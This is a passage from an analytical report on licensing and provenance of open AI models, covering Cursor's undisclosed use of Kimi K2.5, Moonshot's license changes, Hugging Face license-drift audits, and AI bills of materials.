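The opposite reform would add an obligation earlier. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) license, an open-source code license that would also cover any generative model trained on that code. According to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*, the paper appeared in a law journal in February 2026, and Yale News reported on it in June.

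If a programmer publishes a library under CCAI and a company trains a model on it, the model would count as a derivative of the library. The company would then have to disclose the model's architecture and training data, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Хватит халявы*, a news report on the proposal. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this would give programmers more control, encourage open models, and make it harder for companies to "openwash", or call a model open while keeping important parts secret. They accept that open models are easier to misuse, and they want the license to operate alongside regulation of harmful uses.

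Existing licenses might already have some of this effect. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) warns that strict enforcement of a strong copyleft license on training data could require the developer to release the model under a compatible license. But the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* finds no legal certainty about how such duties pass from training data to a model's outputs.

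The license matters only if the company needs the programmer's permission to train. If US courts treat training as fair use, which requires no permission, the company can ignore the license. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes two EU copyright exceptions for text and data mining. One lets anyone mine works unless the owner has opted out, so a programmer would have to opt out before a license like CCAI could take effect. The other lets research organizations mine works for scientific research and has no opt-out.

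The claim that a model is a derivative of its training data is also hard to prove. Henderson and Lemley point out that US courts require a derivative to be substantially similar to a particular original, and a model of many billions of weights rarely resembles one software library. A programmer whose code a model reproduces word for word could use the Munich ruling to argue that the model contains a copy. That argument would cover only memorized code, while CCAI is meant to cover everything the model was trained on. The programmer would also need to know that the company had used the code, and companies rarely publish a full list of their training data.

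## Cursor's Composer 2 and the Kimi K2.5 attribution clause

In March 2026 the coding tool Cursor launched an AI model it had made from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch, although Moonshot's license requires large commercial products to display the model's name. When a user found out, people asked whether Cursor had broken the license. Moonshot then announced that it had authorized the use through a third company, under terms that outsiders could not check.

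### What the clause requires

Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 under the MIT license with one added paragraph, which a commenter named Tepix copied into the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. The paragraph covers any commercial product that uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The company behind such a product must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, traces the paragraph to the license for an earlier model, Kimi K2. That version, which AboutCode's *Modified MIT License* gives in full, differs only in the model's name.

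The name therefore has to appear in the product itself. A blog post crediting Kimi would not satisfy Moonshot's wording, although Meta accepts "Built with Llama" on a website.

The added paragraph also applies to companies that keep their modified weights private. The ordinary MIT license requires the copyright notice to be included in every copy, but Cursor's users never receive a copy of the model because it runs on a server. Without the added paragraph, Cursor would have had no duty to credit Moonshot in its product.

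### How the base model came to light

Cursor's developer, Anysphere, launched Composer 2 on March 19, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* attributed the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means giving an existing model more general training, so an expert could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an existing model, but the post did not name it.

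A developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn set up a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a server and shows what passes between them. One of Cursor's outgoing requests contained the model's internal identifier, which included the string `kimi-k2p5`, where "p" stands for the decimal point.

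BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* describes a second clue, reported by Du Yulun of Moonshot: Composer 2 had the same tokenizer as Kimi, so both split text into the same numbered pieces. Developers seldom change the tokenizer during further training, because the weights were trained on the existing numbering. The match is weaker evidence than the identifier, since Moonshot publishes its tokenizer and anyone could use it in an unrelated model. Du also publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell about license compliance and payment.

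Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. He said Cursor was following the license through the terms of its inference partner, the company that runs the model on its behalf. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

On March 20 Moonshot congratulated Cursor on the launch in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in full. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

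### Whether Cursor was large enough

Cursor had reached an annualized revenue of $2 billion in February, according to *Cursor Ships Composer 2*, a trade press article. That comes to

$2,000 million / 12 = $167 million a month,

more than eight times the threshold. With a little over a million daily users, Cursor was probably far below 100 million monthly users, but the clause applies if a product passes either test. BestHub also concludes that Cursor was over the limit, but bases this on the company's $29.3 billion valuation, which the clause doesn't count.

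Cursor might have argued that the relevant product was Composer 2 and not the whole editor, which also offers other companies' models. On that reading, Composer 2 would have passed the threshold once it brought in 12% of Cursor's revenue ($20 million out of $167 million). The argument also fits the clause poorly, because people use Composer 2 through the editor's interface.

It would have been even harder to argue that Composer 2 is not a derivative. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes starting from Kimi K2.5, training it further on a large, mostly code dataset, and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. This last stage updated all the weights. If the public license is enforceable and was Cursor's only permission, Cursor was required to display the attribution.

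### A quarter of the compute

According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Robinson also said that Kimi accounted for "only about a quarter of the compute" used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot did, which could affect whether EU rules treat Cursor as the provider of a new model.

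The parent model's share of the compute makes no difference to the display clause, which sets no minimum share. Compute is also a poor measure of what a parent contributes. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of it to generate attempts at tasks, and those attempts would mostly fail if the model couldn't already write code. Cursor picked K2.5 after testing candidate base models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, so it evidently valued what the base had already learned.

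Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, shows why a rule based on compute shares would work badly. It started from the same Kimi weights as Composer 2, but *Composer*, Cursor's product page for the model, puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%. If the figures for both releases use the same method, Kimi's share fell from about 25% to 15% only because Cursor did more training. A rule that required credit above 20% would have made Cursor credit Kimi for Composer 2 but not for Composer 2.5.

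### How a partner's contract can replace the public license

A public license is an offer to everyone, and the owner can still make different deals with particular companies. Software companies often do this, for example by selling a commercial license to customers who don't want to follow the open-source one. In Cursor's case there was also a company in the middle, so the permission would have passed through two contracts:

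1. Moonshot agrees with Fireworks that Fireworks may host K2.5 for paying customers, on terms that can differ from the public license.
2. Fireworks lets Cursor train and run the model on its platform under its own customer terms.

Cursor then gets its permission from Moonshot through Fireworks. It doesn't need the public license, so it doesn't have to meet that license's conditions unless one of the two contracts repeats them.

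The arrangement depends on which rights Moonshot gave Fireworks. The MIT text lets anyone sublicense the model, but only under the same conditions, so a host with only the public license can't exempt its customers from the requirement to display attribution.

| How a large company gets K2.5 | Source of its permission | Must it display the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights from a hub | The public license | Yes |
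| Uses a host that has only the public license | The public license, through the host | Yes, whatever the host's terms say |
| Uses a host that has its own agreement with Moonshot | That agreement and the host's terms | Only if those contracts require it |

Moonshot's statement puts Cursor in the last row. It shows that Moonshot approved of the use, but not whether it had approved this particular use before the launch. It also leaves unclear whether the agreement with Fireworks waived the display requirement or simply didn't mention it. These gaps matter little for the legal outcome, since Moonshot was the party with a claim to enforce and had publicly said it was satisfied.

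An outsider could see that the license required products above a revenue threshold to display the Kimi K2.5 name, that Cursor was well above that threshold, and that the launch didn't mention Kimi. Anyone checking compliance from public records would have concluded that Cursor violated the license. If BestHub's account is right, even a Moonshot employee suspected a violation. A model card has fields for the public license, but a host's private agreement doesn't appear there, and neither company has a commercial reason to publish it.

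### Did attribution work?

On a favorable reading, the attribution clause worked. A volunteer identified the base model within hours, without going to court or having access to the weights. Cursor admitted the omission within days and has since named Kimi in its technical report and on its product page. Legal action would have taken far longer and might have failed, because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

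On an unfavorable reading, the discovery was luck. Fynn succeeded because Cursor had left a revealing identifier in traffic that passed through users' computers. Had Cursor called the model `composer-2` there, Fynn would have learned nothing about Kimi from the proxy. The tokenizer would still have been a clue, but someone would have needed a reason to test it. Researchers can settle some such disputes by comparing weights, but Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private.

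Cursor was also unusually visible, as a well-known company making large claims to programmers. Most companies get much less scrutiny. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told two US House committees investigating the use of Chinese AI that it had 25 families of Chinese models in real use, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). This is not evidence that DoorDash broke a license, but it does show how much use of open models is invisible from outside.

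The committees had opened their inquiry in April, the month after the Composer 2 launch, with letters to Anysphere and the rental company Airbnb. In their joint report of November 20, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the report's finding that Composer 2's origin "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". The committees have a reason to stress the danger, since they want to reduce American use of Chinese models, but the record supports them on this point.

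The unfavorable reading is more convincing. The favorable one describes what happened to one famous product with a carelessly handled identifier, and most products have neither the fame nor such an identifier. Even in this case, Moonshot received credit because of public embarrassment, and the credit appeared in documents about the model, whereas the clause concerns the user interface. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a May article by the consultancy Digital Applied, still treated Cursor's compliance with the clause as publicly unresolved.

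### What Cursor did next

The technical report, published later in March, names Kimi K2.5. In early April, the launch post mentioned the report but still didn't name Kimi K2.5, so a customer who read only the post would not have learned of the connection.

Cursor was more open with Composer 2.5. On the product page, it identifies the base as "Moonshot's Kimi K2.5" and says that Composer 2 started from the same weights.

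Cursor may soon stop using Kimi. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model with ten times as much compute. They are training it from scratch, so it would contain none of Kimi's weights. Cursor might still train it on Composer's outputs, but the K2.5 license has no terms on outputs, so the display requirement probably wouldn't apply to the new model. Constantin reports that Anysphere also told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", though it had made no decision and set no timetable. Anysphere did not cite the attribution dispute as a reason.

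### Moonshot's new license

Moonshot changed its terms when it released the weights of its next major model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The K3 license, available in full on Hugging Face, keeps the display duty and both size thresholds, with "Kimi K3" as the name to show. It now exempts internal use and any use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". The public text therefore includes the route Cursor relied on, but to tell whether a given product qualifies, outsiders still need to know which hosts Moonshot has certified and which host the product uses.

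The license also adds a requirement that some hosts sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. It applies to businesses that sell access to language models, give their customers meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data, and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months, counting all affiliated companies. The display clause has the same dollar figure, but for a single month and a single product. A host that earns $2 million a month would exceed the new limit within a year while remaining far below the display clause's limit. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the new limit "comically low" and estimates that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

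These two changes probably mean that fewer products will display Kimi's name. Large hosts have to negotiate with Moonshot, and if an agreement brings certification, their customers no longer have to display the name. The requirement would then fall mainly on large companies that run K3 themselves, which takes a lot of hardware because the model's files total 1.56 TB. Moonshot seems to value payment from hosts more than attribution by their customers.

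The display duty expressly covers derivative works, but the exemption mentions only use of "the Software accessed through" Moonshot's products or partners. The license therefore doesn't make clear whether a company in Cursor's position would have to start displaying the name if it fine-tuned K3 on a certified partner's servers and later moved the result to its own data center.

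## What audits of Hugging Face found

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have compared large numbers of license labels on Hugging Face, and all of them found that restrictive terms tend to disappear downstream. Their estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because they count different things. A changed label also doesn't always mean that someone broke a license.

### From parent model to child model

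About a fifth of the most popular models have use restrictions that a derivative could lose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licenses on 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with usage policies, and 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate policy.

Laufer and colleagues compared licenses on the 320,065 links between parent and child in their family trees of models. The parent's and child's licenses differed on 14.98% of the links, or about 48,000.

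Most of these changes go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licenses so that as many changes as possible went from an earlier license to a later one. Their ordering fits 84% of the changes, whereas the best ordering would fit only about half if people changed licenses at random. The first eight licenses are Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licenses and one license that forbids commercial use. When a model derived from a Gemma model has a different license, that license is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's Gemma terms required distributors to pass on the agreement.

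Some of these license changes add obligations. The GPL comes after Apache 2.0 in the ordering, and someone who modifies an Apache-licensed model is allowed to release the result under the GPL. The 84% therefore measures how consistently licenses change in one direction, not how many derived models violate the terms of the models they were built from.

*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier snapshot of 760,460 models. It found that the license differed between parent and child in 24% of 274,104 pairs.

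| What changed | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both have licenses, with none in common | 36,441 | 13.3% |
| The parent has a license and the child has none | 19,435 | 7.1% |
| The child has a license and the parent has none | 10,548 | 3.8% |
| The child adds or drops one of several licenses | 36 | 0.01% |

The first row is close to the 15% that Laufer and colleagues found, probably because their count leaves out missing licenses. But the pairs in the table seem to include many repeats. Stalnaker and colleagues' map has only 126,320 links between different models, fewer than half of the 274,104 pairs. They also found 53,151 chains with an average of 6.2 models, which would contain

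53,151 × 5.2 ≈ 276,000 links,

so they apparently counted a link again for each chain it belongs to. This gives extra weight to families with many merges, and makes the 15% a safer estimate.

The most common switch, with 11,001 pairs, was from a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use to Apache 2.0, which allows it. Another 7,427 pairs switched from Apache 2.0 to the Creative Commons license, which Apache permits for a modified version. In 2,803 pairs, one model was labeled `llama3` and the other `other`, but some of these may not be license changes, because uploaders often chose `other` for models under the Llama 3 license.

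A more useful figure is the number of pairs that dropped a specific restriction. In 12,445 pairs (11,001 plus 1,444), the parent model is non-commercial but the child allows commercial use. In another 1,180, the child dropped a ban on modified versions. Together these make 13,625 pairs, or 5% of the total. This figure covers only the ten most common switches, so the full count is higher, but the figure also includes the repeats.

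*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes how such a loss affects users. A group of Kurdish speech models was fine-tuned from F5-TTS, which has MIT-licensed code but weights limited to non-commercial use. The permissions for the audiobooks in the training data also rule out derivatives. Neither restriction appears on the model card. A Kurdish developer can use the models for research, but can't be sure it is legal to add another speaker, publish a fix for the models' problem with numbers, or convert the weights to run on a phone.

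A merged model's license terms can be unclear even when its labels are complete. Stalnaker and colleagues traced a model labeled with both Apache 2.0 and a non-commercial license. It was a quantized copy of a merge that had one parent under each license, so its users presumably had to follow both. Hugging Face's metadata can't show whether users must follow both licenses or may choose one, so a user could choose Apache 2.0 and ignore the ban on commercial use.

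Compliance with Llama 3's naming rule was also poor. Of 3,335 models labeled `llama3`, only 14.2% had names that began with "llama3". The true compliance rate is probably higher, because that search would miss a name like "Llama-3-Law", which seems to satisfy the rule. The rate is at most 72.6%, the share of names that contained "llama" anywhere.

People who repackage models sometimes restore missing license information. TheBloke, one of the most prolific uploaders on Hugging Face, quantized a merged model whose maker had listed the license only as `other`. TheBloke recognized that the model came from Llama 2, added Meta's license files, and explained on the model card that both sets of terms seemed to apply. TheBloke had asked Hugging Face how to label such a model, but the company had no official position.

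*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* tests whether license incompatibility is much more common when unlabeled models are included, by predicting missing licenses from a model's tags and configuration file. The predictions more than doubled the number of traceable license chains, from 60,965 to 131,356, but the share of incompatible license sequences rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%.

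These percentages are shares of distinct sequences, not of models. The most common sequence, which involves only Apache 2.0, accounts for about a third of all chains but counts once, just like a sequence that occurs a single time. The method also predicts the license that similar models usually have, which may not be what the uploader or the parent's owner allowed. The result is mildly reassuring about the missing labels, and it doesn't show that a third of models break a license.

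### From datasets and models to applications

Three audits led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada follow licenses further, into applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share source code. The audits take the names of training datasets from Hugging Face's metadata, search GitHub for code that loads a given model, and use the program ScanCode to identify each application's license.

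*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared licenses across 362,424 links between models and the applications that use them. The licenses conflicted in 35.5% of these links, nearly always because the application had a permissive license and the model a more restrictive one. Most of these conflicts involved models with AI-specific licenses, such as Llama and OpenRAIL. Only 0.4% of the applications that used such models had a license of the same kind.

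In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labeled with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD for the documents those licenses require. "Permissive-washing" means labeling something as free to use while leaving out the license text and notices. Of the models, 95.8% lacked the full license text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 permissively licensed applications.

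Large organizations did no better than the average uploader. Fifteen of the most followed organizations had 462 models and datasets in the sample, and seven of those uploads met both requirements. The difference between GitHub and Hugging Face probably reflects their design. GitHub's users expect a LICENSE file in every project, while Hugging Face relies on the model card.

The audit then checked whether applications that used the few models with complete documents reproduced those models' copyright notices. They did so in 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application (5.75%). The check ignored punctuation and capitalization but otherwise required the same words, so it would have missed a reworded notice.

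*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of chains, at least one item had no declared license. The problem often began with the dataset. When a chain started with an unlicensed dataset, its model had a license 88.8% of the time, so a user who checked only the model would not notice that the dataset's license was missing.

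In the other 87,639 chains, every item had a license. Permissive licenses survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations survived in less than 7%. For example, 15,678 chains began with a share-alike dataset, whose license requires adapted versions to have the same terms, but only 739 ended with a share-alike application.

The 95.1% figure is weak evidence that people pass licenses on carefully. About nine in ten application licenses in the 2025 audit were permissive, so a developer who chose a license without looking at the model or its data would usually appear to have preserved a permissive one. The low figures for other licenses are more informative, because they show that developers rarely adjust their choice of license to the model or data they are using.

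### One model and its 21 datasets

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 helps programs find sentences with similar meanings. Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use it. Suppose a company wants to build it into a commercial search tool and checks its license properly.

1. The model's label is Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The repository doesn't include the full license text, but the company can easily find a copy elsewhere.
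2. The model card lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared license, and three have share-alike licenses. The remaining nine have other labels.
3. The company looks for terms that might cover the nine unlicensed datasets. This is worth doing, because a missing label doesn't always mean missing terms. Stalnaker and colleagues checked the datasets behind a group of popular models that includes this one. Twelve had no license tag, but half of those gave some license information elsewhere, such as in a README file.
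4. For the three share-alike datasets, the company has to decide whether a model counts as an adapted version of its training data. If it does, the Apache label is wrong. If it doesn't, the share-alike terms end with the datasets.

The fourth step is a legal question that no court has clearly settled, so even a careful company can't finish the check. Most developers would presumably stop at the first step.

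This model may also have a large effect on the overall results. If the audit counted every combination of its datasets and applications, the model alone would produce

21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains,

or 15% of the total. Its three share-alike datasets would produce up to 4,968 chains, almost a third of all share-alike chains. The audit's filters probably removed some of these, but one publisher's choice of label could still account for thousands of apparent failures.

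The same concentration makes the problem easier to fix. The most influential 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model followed an unlicensed dataset. The sample had 3,120 datasets, so clarifying the terms of at most about 300 would resolve most of these cases.

### Why the survival rates for AI-specific licenses differ

The 2025 audit and the July 2026 audit both measured how often applications keep the AI-specific license of the model they use. The 2025 audit found a rate of 0.4%, and the July 2026 audit found 4.2%, about ten times as high.

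| | Jewitt and colleagues (2025) | Jewitt and colleagues (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6,999 with more than 20 likes | 5,556 that declare training datasets |
| Applications | 136,375 | 24,076 |
| What counts as one case | A link between a model and an application | A chain that also includes a dataset |
| AI-specific licenses that survive | 0.4% | 4.2% |

The audits sampled different models. Many developers of large commercial models don't list their training data, so the later audit probably leaves out much of the Llama family, which is likely to make up a large share of the earlier one. The later audit also gives more weight to models with more datasets. For example, a model with ten datasets and one application contributes ten chains, while a model with one dataset and one application contributes one.

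The audits also seem to treat applications with several licenses differently. The 2025 data contain 513,561 license labels for 136,375 applications, almost four each, because ScanCode detects the licenses of code that developers have copied from elsewhere. If the 2025 audit compared the model's license with each label, an application that used a Llama model and included a Llama license and three permissive ones would produce one match and three failures. The later audit would record a match, because it checks whether the model's license category appears anywhere in the application's set.

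The published details don't show how much each difference contributes. The result for StarCoder, the code-writing model with an OpenRAIL license, falls between the other two results. Of the 321 licensed applications that use it, 7 (2.2%) have an AI-specific license. By every count, very few applications display the model's type of license, though these counts don't show whether they need to.

### When a changed label breaks a license

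**Datasets and models.** Whether a dataset's license binds a model trained on it is disputed. A share-alike license applies to adapted versions of a work, and a model usually contains no recognizable copy of the dataset. If courts decide that such licenses don't apply to models, many of the losses in the July 2026 audit would not violate any license. Of the chains in which every item had a license, 37.5% lost at least one category. This includes 23.9% where the only loss was between dataset and model, and 13.6% with a loss between model and application.

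A dataset's origin can matter even if its license doesn't bind the model. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT license label that the books' owners had never authorized. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that training on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The liability came from copying the books, which someone who only downloads a finished model hasn't done. The main exception would be a model that has memorized protected text, as in the Munich case about song lyrics.

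**Models and applications.** An application can use a model without containing it. A typical program on GitHub names the model in its code, and the user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. The programmer can put their own code under any license. The model keeps its own license, and the user gets the model from its publisher.

The audits search for code that loads a model. Such code shows that an application uses the model, but not that the developer has distributed a copy. The 5.75% figure for copyright notices has the same weakness, because permissive licenses require notices only from people who distribute the work.

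The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how the audit treats this situation. Jewitt and colleagues found that AI-specific licenses commonly require an application to include the model's terms, but allow the application's own code to have a different license. Yet their count treats a permissive application that uses such a model as a conflict. These cases make up 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without them, the rate is

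19,354 / 362,424 = 5.3%.

Jewitt and colleagues got 3.2% when they applied the European Commission's license compatibility table to the same data, and 1.1% with a table from an earlier study. They correctly argue that the older tables miss the special terms of AI licenses. But a label on an application's code doesn't show whether the developer included the model's terms in another file, so the 35.5% is best read as the share of links that someone should check.

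**Missing license texts.** The duty to include a license text falls on people who redistribute a work. A company that publishes its own model as Apache 2.0 may have granted the license without including the text, although Jewitt and colleagues consider such a grant legally uncertain. The 95.8% figure therefore includes both original publishers, who may have broken no rule, and people who modified someone else's model, who probably have. The omission still causes practical trouble because nobody downstream can reproduce a copyright notice that the original publisher never wrote, even though anyone can find the standard Apache text.

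**Missing license labels.** The audit behind the 62.3% figure counts the label `other` as no declared license. It gives ImageNet, a widely used image collection, as a main example of an unlicensed dataset, but Stalnaker and colleagues list ImageNet's label as `other`, which often refers to custom terms. They examined 25 popular models with that label and identified the license for all but two, sometimes by searching other websites. In a random sample of 25, they found no license information for most. The audit therefore sometimes reports that well-known items have no terms when the terms are only hard to find.

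Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, so auditors can't trace dataset licenses to the rest. Publishers who disclose their data may be more careful than others, or they may be more likely to reveal problems that others hide. More models, 29.6%, declare a parent model, so evidence about parent and child models covers about four times as much of the hub.

The results for parent and child models are the most reliable, because a derivative contains its parent's weights and the arguments about training data and separate downloads don't apply. Some owners relicense their own work, but this can't explain most of the changes, since in 83% of the chains that Stalnaker and colleagues traced, the owner of the last model owned none of the earlier ones. When the child of a non-commercial model has an Apache label and a different owner, the most likely explanation is that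 someone ignored or overlooked the restriction. The law on model licenses is unsettled, so it is unclear whether the parent's developer could enforce the restriction.

Some of the application figures are still useful evidence of what users can see. At least 314 applications use StarCoder without any AI-specific license label. Their developers may have done nothing wrong, but someone who installs one of these applications is unlikely to learn that the model comes with a list of forbidden uses.

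### LicenseRec, a tool that suggests compatible licenses

Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a prototype that detects conflicts between licenses. It encodes almost 200 license clauses as permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licenses conflict if one requires something the other forbids, such as publishing source code. The tool starts from an existing compatibility table for open-source software and adds rules for Creative Commons and AI-specific licenses.

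If an application's license conflicts with those of its components, LicenseRec searches for a replacement license. It lists the licenses compatible with each component, keeps those that appear on every list, and ranks them by how often real projects use them. It found at least one suitable license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, and for 78.0% of those between datasets and models.

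In the running example, LicenseRec could help the maker of M only in some cases. If B were under Apache 2.0 and C under OpenRAIL, M could have a license with OpenRAIL's use restrictions. If B were under the GPL, which conflicts with OpenRAIL, no license would be compatible with both parents, and the tool could only advise M's maker to use different ones.

The 86.4% figure means a compatible license exists, whether or not anyone adopted it. Changing an application's license can require the agreement of everyone who contributed code. If the application only downloads a model, the developer could often solve the problem more easily by adding a file with the model's terms and keeping the application's license. LicenseRec also depends on the license labels it is given. M's card lists no license, so a tool that examined only Q and M would have nothing to compare.

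### Automatic warnings on the hub

Jewitt and colleagues propose that Hugging Face and GitHub show the licenses of a model's or application's sources next to its own, and warn users when those licenses conflict. For Q, the site would follow the parent field from Q to M, from M to B and C, and from there to A, so it could show A's license on Q's page even though M's card omits it. Q's uploader wouldn't have to know about A, as long as each earlier uploader had named the immediate parent.

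Adding such a display would take Hugging Face fairly little work, because it already uses the parent field to sort models. In May 2026, Hugging Face (2026) announced a filter that shows only base models, hiding every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized copy. But a user who knows that a model is a derivative still may not know which terms came with its parent. Jewitt and colleagues wrote in July that no existing tool could automatically check licenses along a chain that crosses both sites. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has introduced license warnings since then.

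Hugging Face would first need to catch basic errors in the parent field. Stalnaker and colleagues found 675 models listed as their own parent, and 16,477 references that gave a model's name without its owner. Without the owner, a parent can be impossible to identify. One common reference, "roberta-base", probably refers to Facebook's model, but 39 other models had the same name. Stalnaker and colleagues recommend that the site check entries for obvious mistakes, offer a list of known licenses instead of a blank field, and attach a permanent identifier to each parent so that renaming the parent doesn't break the link.

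Hugging Face could also suggest missing entries. A model's configuration file sometimes retains the name of the model it came from. In an example from *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot still names Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. The site could show the uploader that name and ask for confirmation. Suggesting a license needs more care, because a wrong guess would look like a real grant once the uploader accepted it.

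Warnings would sometimes be wrong, for example when an owner has relicensed its own model or a company has a private agreement like Cursor's. So it would be better to show the parent's license on every derivative's page and let the uploader explain any difference than to block the upload. This would help with the roughly 30% of models with a named parent, but not with derivatives whose uploaders left that field blank, unless the site could identify the parent another way.

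## Signed records and bills of materials for models

License warnings on a hub are only as reliable as the parent and license fields they draw on, and anyone can enter anything in those fields. Software companies had a similar problem with the open-source code in their products and responded with standard component lists and digital signatures. Several groups have adapted both for AI models.

### Listing the parts of a program or model

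Most commercial programs contain components that other people wrote, often hundreds. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components with their versions, suppliers and licenses. If researchers find a security flaw in one component, a company can search its SBOMs for products that contain it.

Such lists work only if everyone writes the name of a license the same way. SPDX, a standard from the Linux Foundation, gives each common license a short identifier, such as `Apache-2.0`, and has rules for combining identifiers. `Apache-2.0 OR MIT` lets the user choose either license, while `Apache-2.0 AND CC-BY-NC-4.0` means both apply. Hugging Face's license field can't express this difference. For a custom license, SPDX lets the author define a new identifier and include the license text.

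The main alternative to SPDX is CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), companies tend to prefer SPDX for license compliance and CycloneDX for tracking security flaws. Both can now describe AI models, in a record usually called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

| What to record | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
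|---|---|---|
| Parent models | A relationship stating that one model descends from another | A "pedigree" entry that lists ancestors |
| Training datasets | A link from the model to each dataset, which has its own entry | A list in the record's built-in model card |
| License | The license the maker declared and, separately, the one the record's author concluded applies | The same distinction, since version 1.6 |

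The distinction between declared and concluded licenses is useful for repackaged models. In the running example, M's maker declared no license. Someone who traced M through B to A could record that none was declared and list A's license as their own conclusion.

The SPDX working group required only a few fields so that people would fill them in. It considered 103 candidate fields, and the version released in April 2024 requires five of the 20 fields for models and six of the 18 for datasets.

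### What governments recommend

In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published 50 minimum elements for such records in May 2026, divided into seven groups. Thirteen elements describe a model, including its producer, license and hash (a short value computed from its files), and ten describe a dataset, including its origin and license.

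A model's lineage has no element of its own. The guidance lists it, along with known weaknesses, as an example of what to put in the model's description, and says it should include models used in distillation as well as fine-tuning. A general element for relationships can also show that one component derives largely from another. An author who used only the description could mention B and C in a sentence that no program would reliably find. None of the 50 elements covers training compute or regulatory class, so a record could include them all and still not help a reader classify a model under a rule like the former US export entry.

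The guidance treats the record's author and the model's producer as separate roles, so a hub or a customer can write a record for a model whose producer never wrote one.

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that the elements are voluntary, unlike parallel duties in the EU AI Act. In July 2026, CISA and agencies from other countries also updated their minimum elements for general software, adding each component's license and hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems may need further elements.

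### What 97,940 generated records contained

Few uploaders will write a bill of materials by hand, so most models will have one only if software can generate it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested OWASP's AIBOM generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator reads a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores it for completeness. The average score was 54.3 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7.

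| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Required fields (format, format version, serial number, record version) | 100% |
| License | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
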